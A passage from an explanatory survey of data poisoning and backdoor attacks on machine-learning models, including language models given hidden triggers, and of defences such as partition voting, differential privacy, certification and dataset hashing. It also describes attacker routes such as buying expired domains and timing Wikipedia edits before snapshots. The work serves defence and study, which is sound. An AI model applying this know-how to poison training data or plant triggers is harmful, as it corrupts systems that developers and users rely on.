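Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a trigger that made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poison's share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When poisoned examples were densely packed, the model needed to see more of them for the attack to work, possibly because it was updated fewer times on poison. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they fine-tuned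 a chat model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger.

In the language-switching experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. An attacker can't easily predict this rate without knowing when in training the victim will use the poisoned documents.

### What these attackers still have to know

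All of these attackers know something about the training data. The supplier in *Wicked Oddities* contributes a whole class, and the attacker who knows only the word "frog" still needs a way to get pictures labelled "frog" into the training set. An attacker can sometimes do this through public lists of web addresses, but a company that takes its own photographs doesn't use those lists.

Attackers who poison images or text also seldom have to guess how the victim represents the data, because nearly everyone represents a picture as pixels and a document as text. But a malware detector may use features that outsiders don't know. In the experiments on Drebin, missing features reduced StingRay's success much more than missing training apps did. The attacks in this section that design triggers from public pictures haven't faced this problem.

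A backdoor also can't achieve every goal. For example, a contractor can't use one to make a filter block a rival's email unless that email already contains the trigger. Of the attacks on images in this section, only the one by Shafahi and colleagues changes the prediction on an unaltered input, and it requires exact knowledge of the network. When the victim is trained from scratch, a targeted attack can succeed much less often if the attacker guesses poorly, as happened with StingRay.

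Success on image benchmarks is limited evidence that these attacks would work on private systems. In most of the tests, the public pictures were the same general kind as the victim's, such as photographs of everyday objects or celebrities' faces. In the clearest test with dissimilar pictures, reported in *Wicked Oddities*, the advantage of choosing which examples to poison shrank or disappeared. A private set of medical scans might differ even more from anything an attacker can download.

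The language-model experiments are much larger and use realistic training text, but they leave a similar gap. Their largest training set had 260 billion tokens, and developers now train leading models on many trillions. If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays about constant over a 20-fold increase in data, it may well do so over the next 50-fold increase, but the experiments don't test that. Developers also filter their text, and a document that ends in random tokens is probably easier to filter out than one that teaches a model to switch languages.

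## Whether secrecy protects, and which defences do not need it

Security engineers usually distrust defences that rely on secrecy, such as hiding the training data from poisoners. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. Too many people know how a system works for it to stay hidden for long, and a key is much easier to replace after a leak. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) take the same view of machine learning and write that hiding a model's architecture isn't a reasonable defence.

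### The training set as a key

Deng and colleagues reply that hiding the training set is different from hiding the system. Their data-oblivious attacker knows everything except which examples the victim drew, and they compare this random draw to the secret randomness that protects a cipher. Their theorem about LASSO proves that such a secret can make a large difference.

The training set is a fairly weak key, though. In the example with 400 rows and 100,000 irrelevant features, an attacker who hasn't seen the data succeeds about once in 32,000 attempts, which makes the training set somewhat harder to guess than a four-digit PIN and far easier than a modern 128-bit key. That may still be enough protection, because the attacker can test a guess only by waiting for the victim to train on the poison. A partial leak does more damage than it would to a real key. An attacker who sees half the rows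 succeeds 14% of the time, whereas someone who learns half of a 128-bit key still has about 18 quintillion possibilities to try.

The comparison also assumes that the training data is newly sampled and private. A company that fine-tunes on a public benchmark loses that secrecy once an attacker learns which benchmark it used. Many developers reuse the same datasets for years, so one leak can expose every developer who uses them. After a leak, a hospital can't replace ten years of patient records the way a bank can replace a stolen key in minutes.

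Even when training data stays secret, the secrecy protects only against attacks that exploit quirks of the particular sample. In the malware experiments by Suciu and colleagues, an attacker who had none of the victim's apps but many similar ones achieved more than half the success rate of an attacker with full knowledge. A backdoor attacker who uses an unusual trigger may need to know even less about the data.

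Deng and colleagues suggest a setting that fits their argument better, in which several hospitals train a joint model using secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that keeps each hospital's records hidden from the others. A dishonest hospital would then have to choose its poison without seeing the other hospitals' data, so the group could reasonably use a defence that works only against data-oblivious attackers. However, the cryptography would also make it harder for anyone to inspect the records for poison.

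They also hope that security will give companies a selfish reason to protect privacy. Companies often neglect privacy because protecting it makes their models less accurate and mainly benefits the people whose data they use. If secrecy also made poisoning harder, the companies would benefit too.

### Drawing the training set at random

A victim who can't hide the data can still hide which examples it will use by subsampling from a larger pool. Blanc and Valiant's equivalence theorem shows that seeing the pool is almost useless to the attacker if the pool is large enough. The random selection then acts as a secret key, and it is a better key than the data because the victim can draw a new selection for every training run.

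The victim has to select the examples after the attacker has planted the poison, and the attacker must not be able to predict which ones. Researchers often publish the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) so that others can repeat their work. An attacker who knows the seed in advance may be able to work out which examples the victim will select.

Random selection protects against some attacks more than others. If an attack relies on a single poisoned image and the victim trains on a random tenth of the pool, the image is left out 90% of the time. An attacker who plants ten such images gets at least one into the training set 65% of the time. In the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, so an attacker would need about 2,500 in the pool to get that many into a random tenth. Random selection barely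 protects the nearest-mean classifier, because its boundary depends on the poison's share of the data, which is about the same in the random tenth as in the pool.

In all these cases the victim gives up 90% of the data. It can recover some of the lost accuracy by bagging, which means drawing many random parts, training a model on each and letting the models vote. Bagging also provides guarantees against poisoning. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, point out that these guarantees are only probabilistic, and that on two standard image datasets they cover less poison than their own method. Their method doesn't choose the parts at random and needs no secret.

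### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Suppose a victim wants to train an image classifier with 50 models.

1. A fixed rule assigns every training example to one of 50 parts. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values of an image, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder.
2. The victim trains a separate model on each part.
3. Each model votes on a new image, and the class with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

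Now suppose 35 models vote "cat" and 15 vote "dog". An added training example goes into exactly one part, so it can change at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from cat to dog, which narrows the gap by two. After nine added examples the vote is still 26 to 24 for cat. A tenth could make it 25 to 25, and the list would decide. In general,

poison tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

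where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't. Here that gives 9 or 10. Removing an example also changes at most one model. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in a different part, so a guarantee against nine changes covers only four altered examples.

The calculation assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control over one model, and that the attacker puts each example where it does the most harm. An attacker who knows D, the rule and all 50 models therefore can't do more harm than the calculation allows for.

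The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on that example. Otherwise, one added example could move others to different parts and change many models at once. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to linked data, such as social networks, under a similar condition. Second, training must be repeatable, so that an untouched part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi achieve this by sorting the examples in each part and fixing the random seed.

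The victim doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use the guarantee. Suppose it has trained on data that may contain poison, and the vote on some image is 35 to 15. If no more than nine of the training examples are poison, training without them would have given the same answer, even if the image carries a trigger.

The table gives the amount of poison that Levine and Feizi's method can provably withstand on at least half of the test images.

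| Dataset | Examples added or removed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 9 | Over 300 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 20 | 176 |

The figures for changed labels come from a second version of the method, in which every model can learn from all the images but uses only the labels in its own part of the data. This works because the images can still be trusted when an attacker changes only labels.

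Nine images are 0.018% of CIFAR-10, and the backdoor attack by Zeng and colleagues used 25. The guarantee for a typical image therefore doesn't cover that attack, though the attack might still fail against 50 models. The method also reduces accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small share of the data. On MNIST, the version that withstood 600 changed labels was a little over 93% accurate, while ordinary classifiers exceed 99%.

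### How much poison any defence could withstand

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, no defence can protect a training set of N examples against more than about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If one example in 1,000 contains the information needed to classify a certain image, a training set of 50,000 has about 50 such examples. An attacker who adds 50 that contradict them leaves the victim unable to tell which are right. The researchers have proved the conjecture in several cases but not in general.

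If the conjecture is true, splitting the data and voting is close to the best possible defence, provided the victim uses the learning method that needs the fewest examples. The victim could then substantially improve its protection only by collecting more data or learning from fewer examples. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, by the same researchers, splits the data differently. It divides the data into smaller parts and combines several of them to train each model. Each model then has more data to learn from, but one poisoned example can affect several models.

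Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) improved the calculation itself in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. Levine and Feizi assume that one changed label can switch any model's vote. If the victim can show that switching any model in the 35-to-15 example takes at least three changed labels, the attacker needs at least 30 to force a tie, so the vote is safe against 29. With the CIFAR-10 training data split into ten parts, the new method guaranteed protection for a typical image against up to 26.5% more changed labels than the older calculation did with 1,000 parts. The method covers only changed labels, and its exact version applies to infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler model that is easier to analyse.

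Voting can work much better against an ordinary attack than its guarantee implies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a test on a language model with about a billion parameters. The researchers poisoned 10% of its preference data, the examples that teach a model which of two answers people prefer, to make it bring up a chosen subject. When the subject was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against a single model but only 1.6% against 20 models that voted on each word or piece of a word. No guarantee based on 20 votes could cover that much poison. However, the poison was not designed to defeat a vote, and an attacker who planned for one might do more damage.

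### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the trained model. During training, the victim caps the influence of each example on the parameters and adds random noise. Let M(D) be the model that results. Training is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example, and for every property a model could have,

chance that M(D′) has the property ≤ e^ε × chance that M(D) has it

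A smaller ε gives stronger protection (e is about 2.718). If the datasets differ by k examples, applying the inequality k times gives a factor of e^(kε).

For example, the property might be that the model classifies a particular photograph as a dog. If that happens in 1% of training runs on clean data and ε is 0.1, ten poisoned examples can raise the chance to at most 2.7%, and 30 can raise it to at most 20%. With 47, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. If ε is 3, the limit is 20% for one poisoned example and above 100% for two.

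Despite its name, this defence doesn't depend on hiding the data. The inequality holds for every pair of datasets, so it holds for whichever D the attacker has seen. Deng and colleagues note that it would hold even if the attacker had chosen the whole training set. The victim could publish every example without weakening the guarantee, as long as the attacker can't predict the noise.

The noise and the cap also limit what the model learns from genuine examples, especially unusual ones. Esfandiari and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy as a significant drawback. Developers can recover some accuracy by accepting a larger ε, but the guarantee then holds only against very small amounts of poison.

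### Calculating the worst attack

Some researchers leave the training method alone and try to calculate how much damage a given amount of poison could do. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* describes how to calculate this exactly by writing the attacker's choices, each step of training and the final test as one optimisation problem, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1 (for example, whether the attacker changes a particular label). The solution is the most harmful attack possible within the attacker's limits. If the solver runs out of time, it still gives a valid upper limit on the damage, though the true maximum may be lower.

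The attacker in this method knows everything, including the random seed. The result therefore applies only to one set of starting parameters and one order of the training examples, and training again with a different seed requires a new calculation. The researchers tested only models with a single linear layer, on datasets of 80 to 320 training examples, with a time limit of one hour. On a dataset of 100 examples, they could prove which attack was the worst only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and more than a billion ways to choose six. An exact answer is far from feasible for a neural network trained on 50,000 images.

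*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* studies the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and also gives the attacker's answer on a chosen input. The researchers prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. To handle larger datasets, they calculate limits on the number instead of its exact value.

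The lower limit comes from splitting the dataset into small parts, solving the problem exactly for each part and adding up the results. This can't overestimate the answer, because label changes that work for the whole dataset must also work within every part. The upper limit comes from adding many copies of the chosen input with the attacker's label, training a classifier, and counting how many of the original training examples it gets wrong. This count is an upper limit because changing those examples' labels would make the classifier fit perfectly.

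The researchers applied both calculations to 15 datasets, with up to 80,136 training examples. The table gives averages over the test inputs for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (0 or 4) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Student essays (as processed by BERT) | 11,678 | 0 | 351 |
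| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

In one case, changing two labels made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. But the gap between the lower and upper limits is usually so wide that a victim learns little about how safe a typical input is. Even on the census data, where the average lower limit is 87, the median lower limit is 0.

A high lower limit also doesn't guarantee safety, because it applies only to classifiers that fit every training label. Real classifiers usually get some training examples wrong, so they could give the attacker's answer after fewer label changes, or none. Making the number of changes given by the upper limit might not be enough for the attack to succeed, since the victim could end up with a different classifier from the one the attacker wants. When the researchers changed the labels behind the upper limits on the census data and trained new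 classifiers, the attack succeeded about a third of the time.

### Detecting poison with a statistical test

Esfandiari and colleagues instead try to recognise poisoned inputs. Their test needs a dataset that the victim knows is clean. The victim trains one model on that dataset and another on the suspect data, then gives both the same input. For each model, the test works out which labels are plausible by comparing the input with examples whose labels are known. If no label is plausible under both models, the test raises an alarm. For example, the only plausible label for a stop sign with a trigger might be "stop sign" under the clean model and "speed limit" under the poisoned one.

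A threshold ε determines how implausible a label must be before the test rules it out. If both datasets are clean and independent of each other, the chance of a false alarm is at most

1 − (1 − ε)²

or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. This limit doesn't depend on what an attacker knows or how much computing power they have. Esfandiari and colleagues also prove that the test can detect every effective trigger attack, but their definition of "effective" does much of the work. It requires that the attacker's label be the only plausible one under the poisoned model and implausible under the clean model, and in that case the two models can't agree on any label.

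The test did well on a simple patch trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% and a threshold of 0.05, it missed 2.4% of poisoned inputs on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on traffic signs, and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean inputs. It did much worse when the poison was sparse. At a poisoning rate of 0.002% on CIFAR-10, it missed almost half of the poisoned inputs, and the attack still succeeded 69% of the time.

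The researchers also tried Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that slightly alters training images but not the target image. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 training runs. The test missed 9% of the attacks and raised false alarms 3% of the time.

The test requires clean data, so a victim can't always use it. It suits a company that starts with a carefully checked dataset and later adds material from strangers. A developer who has scraped everything from the web has no clean data to compare against. Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data the test requires.

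### Records of where data came from

A victim can also check the data before training. For datasets that consist of web addresses, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. Users hash each image they download and discard any that doesn't match. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its images. The attacker's knowledge doesn't matter, because nobody can feasibly make a different image with the same hash.

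The hash check also discards images that have changed harmlessly, because resizing a picture or saving it in a new format changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues measured this on Conceptual Captions 3M, an older dataset of captioned web images. About 2.9 million of its images were still online, but only about 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so requiring exact matches would discard most of the dataset.

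A hash also can't be used to tell whether an image was clean when the maintainer listed it. Someone who edits a Wikipedia article just before the periodic snapshot gets the edit into the official copy, and the hash of that copy will be correct. Taking snapshots at unpredictable times would make this harder, as would waiting until other editors have had time to review recent changes.

Provenance records cover more of the data's history, such as who supplied each example, when it arrived and how the victim processed it. They don't identify the poisoned examples, but if a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the victim can use them to find and remove everything that supplier contributed, then retrain. Esfandiari and colleagues caution that standard security procedures don't stop insiders or attackers who steal a trusted developer's credentials. They also warn that a digital signature confirms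 who published a model, but the publisher may have trained it on a poisoned model's answers.

### Publishing or withholding the data

Secrecy makes outside checks harder. Carlini and colleagues could search two large datasets for signs of earlier attacks because the datasets' maintainers had published the lists of web addresses. Outsiders can also find wrong labels and private material in public data, and researchers can use it to repeat experiments. But Carlini and colleagues learned from those lists which expired domains an attacker would want to buy.

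Developers could treat past and future data differently, because hiding future sources and collection dates does more for security than hiding old examples. To get poison into a training set, an attacker must know where the victim will collect data next. Knowing which examples the victim has already collected only helps the attacker design the poison, and attackers with good substitute data often manage without that knowledge. However, old examples can reveal future sources when a victim keeps returning to the same websites.

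Publishing the examples after collection ends would let outsiders inspect them when it is too late for anyone to poison that training run. It would still help an attacker prepare for the next run if the victim reuses most of the data. The summaries that the EU and California require reveal much less about individual examples, but they are also much less useful for finding poison.

If privacy or copyright prevents publication, a developer could publish a single hash of the whole dataset and show the data only to an auditor. The auditor could then confirm that the developer hadn't swapped the data since publishing the hash. Publishing a separate hash for each example would be riskier, because anyone with a copy of a public image could check with certainty whether it was in the training set. An attacker could use this membership test to make a much better guess at the training data.
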